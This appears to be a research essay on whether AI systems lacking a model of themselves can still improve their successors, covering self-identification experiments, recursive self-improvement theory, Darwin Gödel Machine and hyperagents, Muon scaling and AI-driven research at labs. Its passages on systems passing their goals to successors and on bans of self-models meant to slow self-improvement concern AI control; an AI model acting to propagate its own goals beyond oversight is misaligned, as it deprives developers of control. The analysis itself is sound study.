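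Users' reports of what talkie says about itself are striking but anecdotal. ArisC, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported that talkie, when asked what it is, says it is a man and claims to remember its childhood. In another exchange, posted under the title *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, it described itself as an unmarried writer, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton. The wording of that prompt strongly encouraged a human biography.

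The answers are what one would expect from a model that has learned how people in old books answer such questions. They also fit Šekrst's results for Pythia. A transformer doesn't seem to discover that it is a machine just by being one, even when asked. But talkie could hardly have given the right answer, because it lacked the concept of a language model, which a system that had studied thousands of transformers would have.

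Talkie is also less isolated from the modern world than its training data suggests. Some later text got past the filters, so the model has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers during training, then fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably made its behavior more modern, and an earlier version wrote in lists after the process.

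Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care when teaching their model to follow instructions. They first trained the model, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. For the instruction training, an automatic check rejected any answer containing words that were not in the historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote 1,000 of the questions, which people then reviewed. But the model learned its answers from old books, so it had little chance to pick up the manner of a modern assistant.

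Both models still differ from a restricted system because they learned from people who wrote "I", which gave them human identities to imitate. A system that had learned only from network experiments would have no such identity and no developer's statement that it was an AI. It might describe itself as a transformer, or it might have no answer.

### An experiment on a restricted system

Researchers could test the restricted case by training networks from scratch on code, equations and the results of experiments on small networks. The training data would contain no first-person text and nothing about AI assistants or the networks in the study. Researchers could enforce this by using Luo and colleagues' method to automatically reject any document containing words outside an approved vocabulary.

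A good test would give such a network a choice where the right answer depends on its architecture. Asking it what it is would be a worse test, because it might never have learned what "you" means. For example, half the networks could be transformers and half could use Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer. The researchers would invent two notations for arithmetic problems, A and B, and include reports in the training data that transformers make fewer mistakes with A and Mamba networks make fewer with B. Each network would then choose a notation for problems it has to solve, before trying either. It would need earlier practice at choosing tools that improve its results, but only with tools that work equally well for both architectures.

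A transformer might choose A for some reason that has nothing to do with what it has read. The researchers could control for this by training a second set of networks on data with the two claims swapped. If *d* is the share of transformers that choose A minus the share of Mamba networks that do, then

effect of self-identification = (*d* with the original claims − *d* with the swapped claims) / 2

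Suppose that 70% of transformers and 40% of Mamba networks choose A with the original claims, so *d* is 0.3. With the swapped claims, the shares are 50% and 60%, so *d* is −0.1. The effect is 0.2. If transformers had a preference that didn't depend on which claims they read, it would add the same amount to *d* in both cases and cancel out.

The researchers could then add possible sources of self-identification one at a time. Some networks would get an unlabeled record of their own test results, and others would get the same kind of record labeled as their own. Others would be told that they are neural networks, and still others would read ordinary text about AI assistants. If the effect appeared only in networks that had been told what they were, withholding that information might be enough to prevent self-identification. If it appeared in networks that had seen only experiments on other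 networks, deep learning science alone would have been enough to produce self-identification.

A cheaper version could start with a model like talkie and teach it deep learning science in impersonal language. This would test whether a model that describes itself as a man from Virginia starts to treat facts about transformers as facts about itself. But such models may not be capable enough to learn the science. When given examples of Python programs, talkie and similar models could only write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples.

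In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, small models could recall a chatbot's description but were much worse at acting on it. Small networks trained from scratch could have the same problem, so a negative result would be hard to interpret. The researchers would need to test several sizes and let the networks write out their reasoning. They would also need to check whether a network could choose the right notation for another network when told that network's architecture. If it could but chose no better than chance for itself, the missing step would be self-identification.

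## How a system can improve its own successors without a model of itself

Even a system that never identified itself as a transformer might be able to build better transformers. Arbital's reason for limiting self-models was to make recursive self-improvement harder, so banning them accomplishes little if self-improvement works just as well without them.

Early writers differed on whether self-improvement involves a self-model. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. In the same year, Minsky expected rapid progress as a machine improves "both itself and its model of itself". Good's argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so it holds even if the machine doesn't know that it is one.

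Yampolskiy (2015) quotes both passages in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He distinguishes ordinary self-improvement, in which software gets better over time, from recursive self-improvement, in which it also gets better at improving itself. Recursive self-improvement could replace most of the code from one generation to the next, so he asks what "self" still refers to. He answers that the system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. For neural networks, that different system would usually be a successor, a later AI system that developers build partly with the results of an earlier one's research.

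### The improvement loop

Suppose a developer asks a research system for a better way to set weight decay in transformers. The work could go like this:

1. The system reads earlier results and proposes a rule that lowers weight decay as networks get larger.
2. It trains many small transformers, half of them with the new rule.
3. It measures their loss on data they haven't seen.
4. It repeats the comparison at several larger sizes to check that the gain lasts. Verma's 85-million-weight transformer, which collapsed at a weight decay that suited a small one, shows why this is necessary.
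5. The developer uses the rule to train the next large model.
6. That model, the successor, gets the next research assignment.

The system needs general knowledge of networks to propose the rule, the ability to write and run code to test it, and statistics to measure the results and scale up. It doesn't need to represent itself as a transformer. The loop would work just as well if the system were a Mamba network, as long as its results applied to whatever the developer trained next. The successor doesn't need information about which system discovered the rule, either.

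In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes describes a version of this loop for an AI with no concept of itself. Its users hold up a giant mirror, tell the oracle that the thing in the mirror is a self-unaware AI oracle, and ask, "How might scientists make this type of system better?" They could also film the oracle doing a calculation and give it the video to study.

Perry's supermarket mirror example illustrates how a system could improve its successors without a model of itself. A shopper who doesn't recognize his own reflection won't stop to fix his torn sack, but he could still tell a clerk exactly how to fix the one in the mirror. Perry's shopper needed to recognize himself only because he had to fix the sack himself. In the improvement loop, the developer or an automated training program can act on the system's findings.

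Byrnes considered this a safe kind of self-improvement, provided that someone could verify that the oracle was self-unaware. But a developer who bans self-models to prevent self-improvement would not prevent this kind.

### Improvement without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a more general model of AI progress, in which recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate more and more human tasks. AI research consists of such tasks, including developing training algorithms, searching for architectures, building benchmarks and designing chips, so advances in AI will also automate more of the research and speed up further advances. No single task requires a system that can do all the others, and no part of the process corresponds to a self that improves.

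Drexler argues that having one agent rewrite itself would not be simpler, as people often imagine it would be, because drawing a boundary around a complex process doesn't simplify its contents. Putting all of AI development inside one agent would add the difficulty of integrating it without improving performance. Developers also have practical reasons to keep development separate from use. They can collect data from thousands of copies of a system, train an improved version centrally, and test it before release. The released version can stay fixed, and a translation system, for example, doesn't need to include the machinery for developing AI.

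Drexler expected this work to use many specialized tools. *The AI Scientist* shows that one system can fill more of the roles than his account suggests. But this doesn't affect his main point, because the research process still improves through its results. He also doesn't rule out that someone will build a self-modifying agent, and he acknowledges that advanced AI services would make one easier to build.

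If Drexler is right, checking each system separately for a self-model could miss the improvement. One network could propose architectures, another could tune optimizers and a third could evaluate the results. All three could lack a self-model and still produce better and better networks together.

### Systems that improve AI systems

Several real systems already do part of this, and they have very different amounts of information about themselves.

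A learned optimizer has almost none. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained one on about 6,000 small problems, ranging from language models to simple mathematical functions. For each weight *w* of the network in training, the optimizer outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*, and changes the weight by the rule

new *w* = old *w* + exp(*a*) × *b*

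Besides gradients, it receives the weights and summary information such as the network's loss on training and validation data. On average, it did slightly better than lightly tuned standard optimizers.

The optimizer learned something like weight decay, although nobody had programmed it to. The researchers tested it on the loss ½(*x* − *y*)², for which every point with *x* = *y* is equally good. Adam went to the nearest such point, but the learned optimizer also shrank *x* and *y* toward zero.

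Metz and colleagues then used the optimizer to train new learned optimizers from scratch. They compare this to a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, becoming complete enough to compile itself. As with the optimizers that trained each other, the process involved no self-identification. Information that the new network resembled the optimizer would not have helped, because the optimizer could only respond by outputting another *a* and *b*.

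AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that works on program code. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), its users supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores the results. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones go into a database from which the next round starts. In 2025 Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that proposes the changes.

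The same loop works on code that has nothing to do with AI. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a method for calculating with data that stays encrypted. A user could likewise present a piece of Gemini's training code as a program to speed up, without saying what it is for. The system does depend on a good problem statement and a good way to score solutions. Experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding problem statements and scoring methods that led it to valid solutions.

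The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) comes closer to improving itself, because it edits its own code. It is a coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools such as a command line. The process starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, an agent from the archive writes a modified version of itself, which then has to solve a set of coding problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Hyperagents* that the agent's score on the Polyglot coding benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights did not change.

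A handwritten procedure, which the agent can't change, uses the code and past results to select what the agent should improve. This works for programming because a better programmer is also better at rewriting an agent. It wouldn't work for poetry, since an agent that wrote better poems would be no better at editing its own code.

Zhang and colleagues therefore made that procedure editable too. Their "hyperagent" contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites both of them. The initial meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, and the number of rounds left. The system's score at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71%, though the initial zero was mostly due to answers in the wrong format. Its score at designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

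In a version "without self-improvement", the original meta agent made all the changes. This version stayed at 0 on the papers and reached 0.213 with the robot. The two versions started with the same information about the code, but only the other one let an improved meta agent carry out the next round. The comparison is good evidence that feedback matters, but it doesn't test the effect of self-knowledge or self-identification.

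Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve agents that grade solutions to olympiad-level math problems. The hyperagents produced substantial gains, while the original meta agent produced a median gain of zero in 50 rounds. The hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general, helped by additions such as a lasting memory and a record of each version's performance.

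Later designs mostly change how the process chooses among versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, judges an agent by how well its descendants do. This helps because the agent with the best score doesn't always produce the best successors. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares agents that attempted the same task to find out which traits are worth inheriting. Both methods rely on tests of many agents, so no agent has to predict its own potential.

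### The Gödel machine

These systems take their name from a theoretical design that does need a self-model. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms, or formal assumptions, about its hardware, its environment, its goal and its own initial code. The usual goal is to maximize

*u* = expected value of *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)

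where *r* is the reward at each time step, *t* is the present and *T* is the end of the machine's life.

Part of the program searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than keeping the old one. Keeping the old program includes the option of finding an even better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. When the search succeeds, the machine switches, which can replace any part of its software, including the search itself.

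The Gödel machine's program, like Minsky's Turing machine, can contain a full description of its own code without paradox, so the machine has a detailed specification of itself. Its designers also supply the self-identification by making a proof about the program described in the axioms trigger a change to the running program.

The Gödel machine needs this self-model because it has to know that a change will help before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a copy, changes the copy and runs a test. Experiments do the work of the proof, which removes most of the need for self-description:

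| System | What it changes | Information about itself | How it judges a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Weights of new learned optimizers | None that it can recognize | Loss |
| AlphaEvolve | Code, including code for training Gemini | None required | Score from an evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agent code | Its code and test results | Coding problems |
| Hyperagents | Its agent code, including the part that makes changes | Its code, test results and rounds left | Tests in several subjects |
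| Gödel machine | All of its software | Axioms for its hardware and initial code | Proof |

Experiments can mislead. A Gödel machine relies on proof instead, so it must ignore every improvement that it can't prove, and Zhang and colleagues consider the approach impractical.

Proof also gives no protection if the goal measures the wrong thing. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study a learner that accepts any change it can prove will immediately raise its score. If the score rewards a close fit to existing data and more capacity, the learner can keep expanding until it loses any guarantee of learning from new data. Capacity here is roughly the largest number of examples that the learner could fit whatever their labels were. Their remedy is to cap capacity and accept a change only if

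new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

where ε is the margin of error of the measurement and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. If both are 1 percentage point, the measured error has to fall by at least 3 points. In their simulations, a learner with both safeguards made a few early changes and stopped, while learners without them kept changing and got worse.

The guarantee covers every possible kind of data, so a learner can exceed the cap and still do well in practice. Verma's transformers could have memorized every training sum, and many of them generalized anyway. But the remedy shows that even a safeguard against harmful self-modification can work without a detailed self-model. It requires fresh data and a limit on size, which a developer can supply.

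### A simple growth model

How far the loop can go depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose the first successor is 30% better than the original system, and each later gain is *r* times the previous one. After *n* generations, ability relative to the start is

1.3 × (1 + 0.3*r*) × (1 + 0.3*r*²) × … × (1 + 0.3*r*^(*n* − 1))

| *r* | After 10 generations | In the long run |
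|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 times the start | Levels off near 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | Levels off near 16 |
| 1 | 13.8 | Grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 47.9 | Grows without limit, ever faster |

Yampolskiy gives an example with a very low *r*. A program that makes other programs faster might make itself 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second time, and soon not faster at all. That gives an *r* of 0.15 and a total gain of about 24%. His definition of recursive self-improvement requires gains that grow over time, or an *r* above 1. The hyperagents don't meet it, since Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

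Self-knowledge doesn't appear in the formula, but neither do computing power, the supply of good ideas, or anything else that determines the gains. A self-model would matter if it increased the first gain or *r*. Even a small effect could be important, because raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 16.

### The computability argument

Yampolskiy sketches one of the arguments that purport to show that no system can improve itself beyond a fixed limit. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. On this argument, no program can make itself able to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

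*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that when a system revises its own code, including the code that makes the revisions, anything the revised system can decide could already be decided by a fixed program with the same resources. The fixed program can simulate the whole process by storing each version as data, carrying out each revision and running the final version. No amount of revision therefore lets a system solve the halting problem for programs with those resources, which means correctly determining for every such program whether it will ever stop.

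The theorem assumes that each revision follows a computable rule and that the final system always gives an exact answer. It counts every outside source of information, such as a teacher or a database, among the system's resources. Most importantly, it sets no limit on time or memory. By this standard, an old laptop with unlimited storage can compute everything a frontier language model can, although it might take thousands of years. In the same sense, a child who hasn't yet learned long division is able to do it, because learning counts as part of the procedure.

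The argument therefore has almost no bearing on the growth model, which concerns what systems can do with realistic resources. Lu agrees that the theorem doesn't limit practical improvement, and gives the example of a system that stores more and more answers in a table, so that it can answer a growing range of questions quickly without being able to decide anything new. Deep learning science is another example. Experiments on small networks are computations, so in Lu's sense they may add nothing that the system couldn't have worked out by itself, but in practice they are how researchers find better ways to train networks.

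The theorem also holds equally for systems with and without self-models. It gives no reason to expect that banning self-models would slow improvement down.

### Where a self-model could help

A self-model could help a system diagnose failures. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes giving such agents an explicit model of their identity, goals, authority and the likely effects of changes to them. It cites earlier systems that estimate their own competence to choose a strategy, decide whether to use a tool, or hand a task to a specialist. Such knowledge is clearly useful during a task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a coding agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that modifies its tools while it works. The agent could hardly do this without information about which tools it has.

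Having a model of itself helps a system less when it is building a successor, because there is time to run tests and give the records to another system. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, an outside model used such a record to predict a model's behavior better than that model predicted its own. A research system could diagnose its own failures in the same way, even from a file labeled only "run 17".

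Yampolskiy suggests that a system might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. This would seriously hinder a system that needed a complete self-model to redesign itself, but it is less of a problem for the loop, which can find a better weight decay setting by trial and error on small networks.

Preserving goals is a more plausible reason for a system to need a self-model. A system that has a goal has a reason to build successors that share it. Yampolskiy asks whether the part of the code that contains the goals has to stay the same from one generation to the next. In a neural network, there may be no such part to copy. He also cites Löb's theorem, a result in logic, which he takes to mean that a consistent mathematical system can't assert that everything it proves is true. An AI that relied on proof would therefore have trouble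 showing that a successor using the same rules was reliable, however well it understood itself.

Tests can't establish that a successor has its predecessor's goals either. In an example from Lu, a learner must find a hidden rule about numbers written in binary. The correct rule gives "yes" if exactly one of the last two digits is 1. Another rule gives "yes" if the third digit from the right is 1. Both give "no" for 3 and "yes" for 5 and 6, but only the correct rule gives "yes" for 1. Similarly, a successor's goals could match its predecessor's in every test but differ in a situation nobody had tried.

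Keeping a system from identifying itself wouldn't necessarily stop it from passing on its goals. A system that wanted as many theorems proved as possible could conclude that networks with that goal would prove more theorems, without thinking of the goal as its own. But a goal that exists only as a pattern in billions of weights may be impossible to state so simply. To pass on such a goal, the system might have to examine its own weights or training records and know that they were its own.

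## How much skill in building AI this research gives

A system can improve its successors without a model of itself, but it still needs the skill. In the improvement loop, the research system contributed a rule for weight decay, which is only one of many settings in a large training run. How much that skill helps in building a large model depends on whether results from small networks hold for large ones, how good AI systems are at getting such results, and what else the work requires.

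### From a speed contest to very large models

The optimizer Muon is an example of a discovery that moved from small networks to large ones. It set the third record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as they can.

The weights between two layers form a grid of numbers, called a matrix, and so does their gradient. Muon takes a running average of recent gradients, M, which one can write as a sum of simple patterns of change:

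M = σ₁P₁ + σ₂P₂ + σ₃P₃ + …

Each σ is the strength of a pattern P. Muon keeps the patterns but sets all the strengths to about 1:

new weights = old weights − η × (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …)

If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent changes the weights 100 times as much along the first as along the second. Muon changes them about equally, so the network also learns the weaker pattern. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's step separately, without using patterns across the matrix.

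Some of the theory behind Muon comes from artificial tasks. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyzes a simple network that has to store associations between items, and derives how quickly the loss falls as the amount of data grows. The paper then checks the result on language models with about 100 million parameters by fitting the formula

L(D) = L* + a/D^γ

where D is the amount of data, L* is the loss that remains however much data there is, and a larger γ means faster improvement. As the theory predicted, γ was larger for Muon than for plain gradient descent. An artificial task can therefore reveal which of two methods will do better on real text. However, plain gradient descent is an easy opponent, because developers had long since replaced it with AdamW for language models.

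Other theory about gradient descent carries over only partly to Muon. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½hx², where h is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so once h exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot the minimum by more each time. Networks often train close to this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability. An idealized version of Muon has a similar limit in small models. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the loss still balances at an edge when Muon trains language models, but without the reversals in step direction that accompany this balance under gradient descent.

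The Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train much larger models. It trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), scaling Muon up required adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates for different weights. Moonshot then used a variant called Muon-clip for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 Small, although it uses only a fraction of them for any one token.

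### How Muon's advantage changes with size

Muon works in very large models, but its advantage may not last. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned the settings of each optimizer separately, changing one at a time until nothing helped. Then they estimated how much data AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss:

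speedup = tokens AdamW would need / tokens the other optimizer used

| Model size | Speedup of the best matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon |
|---|---|
| 130 million | Up to about 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | About 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated, Muon only) | Slightly below 1 |

A speedup of 1.4 saves 29% of the training data, while a speedup of 1.1 saves only 9%. Muon's extra calculations can make each step up to about 10% longer, which could cancel out the smaller gain. The 1.2-billion-parameter models trained with Muon did no better on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW.

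Earlier papers had claimed that several new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that many of these claims relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW about twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap beat it at 16 times.

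Rules for choosing settings carried over to larger models better than the ranking of optimizers did. The researchers fitted formulas for how the best settings change with model size and amount of data. They used 12 combinations of the two, with no model above 520 million parameters. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best a full search found. Weight decay was one of the AdamW settings whose best value changed with scale, so a research system would do better to look for a rule for how it should change than for a single good value. The collapse of Verma's larger transformer also suggests this.

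The prediction for 7 billion parameters is uncertain because the largest model used to make it had only 1.2 billion. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* describes Muon as increasingly common in the training of large language models, so developers presumably see some advantage. Kimi K2 shows that a variant of Muon works for a model of its size, but Moonshot would have needed a second, equally large training run with a well-tuned AdamW to show that the variant is better.

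A restricted system can get useful ideas from small experiments, but it can't reliably predict from them how useful those ideas will be in larger models. Muon came from experiments on language models, and its advantage still seemed to shrink by three quarters when the models were ten times larger. A system that had only trained tiny networks to do modular addition would have to extrapolate much further.

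### Predicting the results of experiments

Large experiments are expensive, so researchers need to guess which ideas are worth testing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could make such guesses. It gave them pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which method had done better on more benchmarks.

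GPT-4.1 picked the winning idea from a pair about 52% of the time. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for searching earlier papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair included an idea published after the model's training data ended. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same winner when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs about language processing. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). The test is too small to show precisely how much better the system was, but the experts clearly found the task hard. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on a set of unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about.

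GPT-4.1 and the other models in this study are now old. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that smaller fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at similar comparisons. But it doesn't establish how much such forecasts help when a system also has to come up with the ideas.

In both studies, the models had read a great deal of human writing about AI. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) comes closer to the restricted case because it measures what a model gains from records of experiments. The researchers collected 2,653 records from nine research setups. The experiments took about 172,000 hours of computation on H100 chips. Each record describes a change to a training or inference method and its effect. They gave some of the records to Claude Opus 5 and asked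 it to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen.

They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the changes in exactly the right order and 0 if its order has no relation to the results:

| Records available to the model | Average correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| From the same setup (five setups) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Only from other setups (five pretraining setups) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

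The two rows cover different setups, so the gains within each row matter more than the difference between rows. Records from other setups also helped the model choose which experiments to run. When it picked three of 16 changes, having the records roughly halved the gain it lost by missing the best one.

Records helped more than extra reasoning did. In one setup, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Across 13 language models, the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. Similarly, Wen, Si and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of past comparisons worked well, but fine-tuning it on its own written reasoning didn't help.

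This suggests that a system could learn to predict training results mainly from experiments, which a restricted system would have many of. But background knowledge also mattered. In one case, the researchers tried a variant of Muon in a setup that already used Muon. A simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 because similar changes had helped elsewhere. Claude, without any records, predicted a decline of 0.035, and the actual decline was 0.036. Claude presumably knew enough about Muon to see that the variant would add little to a setup that already used Muon.

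The records that carried over between setups also came from language models of similar size, with 100 to 190 million parameters, so they don't show whether experiments on artificial tasks would help in the same way. Researchers could test this by giving a model only records from tasks like clock arithmetic and asking it to rank changes to a language model's training. If the ranking improved, they could repeat the test with larger language models to find where the benefit ends. An ordinary model's background knowledge would still complicate the result, so the best test would use a model trained on no text about AI research.

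### What happens inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

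OpenAI estimated how long each assignment would have taken a person, so the time bands are approximate. The mix of assignments may also have changed between March and October. The figures would understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, or overstate it if researchers learned which assignments agents do well and gave them more of those.

The differences between tasks are better evidence of what a restricted system would lack. OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Their success varied this much even though they had learned from a huge range of human text and code.

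Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa analyzed this figure in a piece listed in the *Notes* of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate is much lower than eight because people also use code for less valuable work when code is easier to produce. Neither number measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve.

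Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR plotted the losses of 13 models on the same set of OpenAI's code by release date. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a point chosen to match the data, and left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

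*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation for the bend in the curve than AI research by AI, so the bend is not a reliable measure of that research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large supply of unused computing power at nearly the same time. The company's president had described the model released around the bend as the result of two years of research. The explanation fits the timing well, although it doesn't rule out that AI agents also contributed.

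The measurements have weaknesses too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and that the set of test code is small. It adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), likewise notes that pretraining loss doesn't include what models learn from reinforcement learning, where they practice solving problems and writing code.

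Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The company figures are good evidence that general AI systems already do a substantial amount of AI research. They are much weaker evidence about a restricted system, because no company has reported what its agents could do without their knowledge of human text, existing models and the company's own code.

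### Five skills

Building a frontier model takes at least five skills: understanding training, writing code, running large clusters of computers, preparing data and choosing research directions. A system confined to artificial tasks would learn some of these much better than others.

The system would learn most about training. The theory of Muon shows that an artificial task can predict which optimizer will improve faster with more data, and Wang, Liu and colleagues show that records from one network can help predict results in another. The system could also learn general habits, such as tuning both methods before comparing them and testing a change at several sizes. It would miss effects that appear only in large networks or with natural text, unless someone told it about them.

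An AI doing this research would learn some programming, because it needs code to run its experiments. Muon's main calculation is short and works in both small and large networks. But code for a large project has to fit in with the rest of the project, not just run as an experiment's code does. METR's *Notes* describe a test from early 2026 in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic checks. A system that had written only small experiments would probably have even more trouble meeting such standards.

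The AI would learn almost nothing about large clusters from experiments that fit on a single chip, because those experiments don't involve dividing work among chips. *Dion* (2025) considers what it would take to use Muon for a training run like that of Llama 3 405B, which processed 15.6 trillion tokens in about a million steps on 16,384 chips. Muon would in theory add only 0.5% to the computation, but the existing way of running it on many chips repeats some of the same work on different chips, and dividing the work better would require the chips to exchange much more data.

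Preparing data is probably the largest gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with typical recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better architectures, optimizers and other changes to the model reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

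In clock arithmetic, a short program generates all the data, and every example is correct. A system that had worked only on such tasks would have no experience of deciding which web pages to keep, and a ban on modeling people would make it hard to acquire any. It could still compare datasets without reading them, by training a small model on each and measuring the results, but somebody would have to supply the datasets and choose the benchmarks. Patel and Han mention the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like ones that automated researchers could find through such tests.

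The system would learn to choose between research directions, but only for a goal that somebody else had set. It could get good at predicting which of 16 changes would lower the loss most, but somebody has already decided that this loss is worth lowering. Lowering the loss is a reasonable goal for an optimizer, but the developer of a chatbot has to decide what counts as a good answer, which problems users care about and which risks matter. A system that knew nothing about people could hardly make these decisions, even if it predicted experiments perfectly.

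### Whether the missing skills matter

The missing skills may be a minor obstacle, because other people and AI systems already have them. Someone who develops a method like Muon for a small contest doesn't need to own a cluster, because a company that has one can read the results and adapt the method. A restricted system could hand its findings to engineers or to an unrestricted coding agent. AlphaEvolve needed only a program to change and a score to improve, yet it helped speed up Gemini's training.

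Progress on training methods is also useful without progress on data. Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so their effects roughly multiply. Together they reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of about

3.7 × 12.0 ≈ 44

If a restricted system had doubled the pace of improvements to the model, that factor would have been 3.7², or about 13.7, over the same period. The total would then have been about 164, without any extra progress on data. This is a rough illustration, since nobody knows whether there were enough good ideas to go that fast.

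The opposing argument is that a new method has to pass through every stage before it improves a frontier model, so the slowest stages limit the pace. If a system speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

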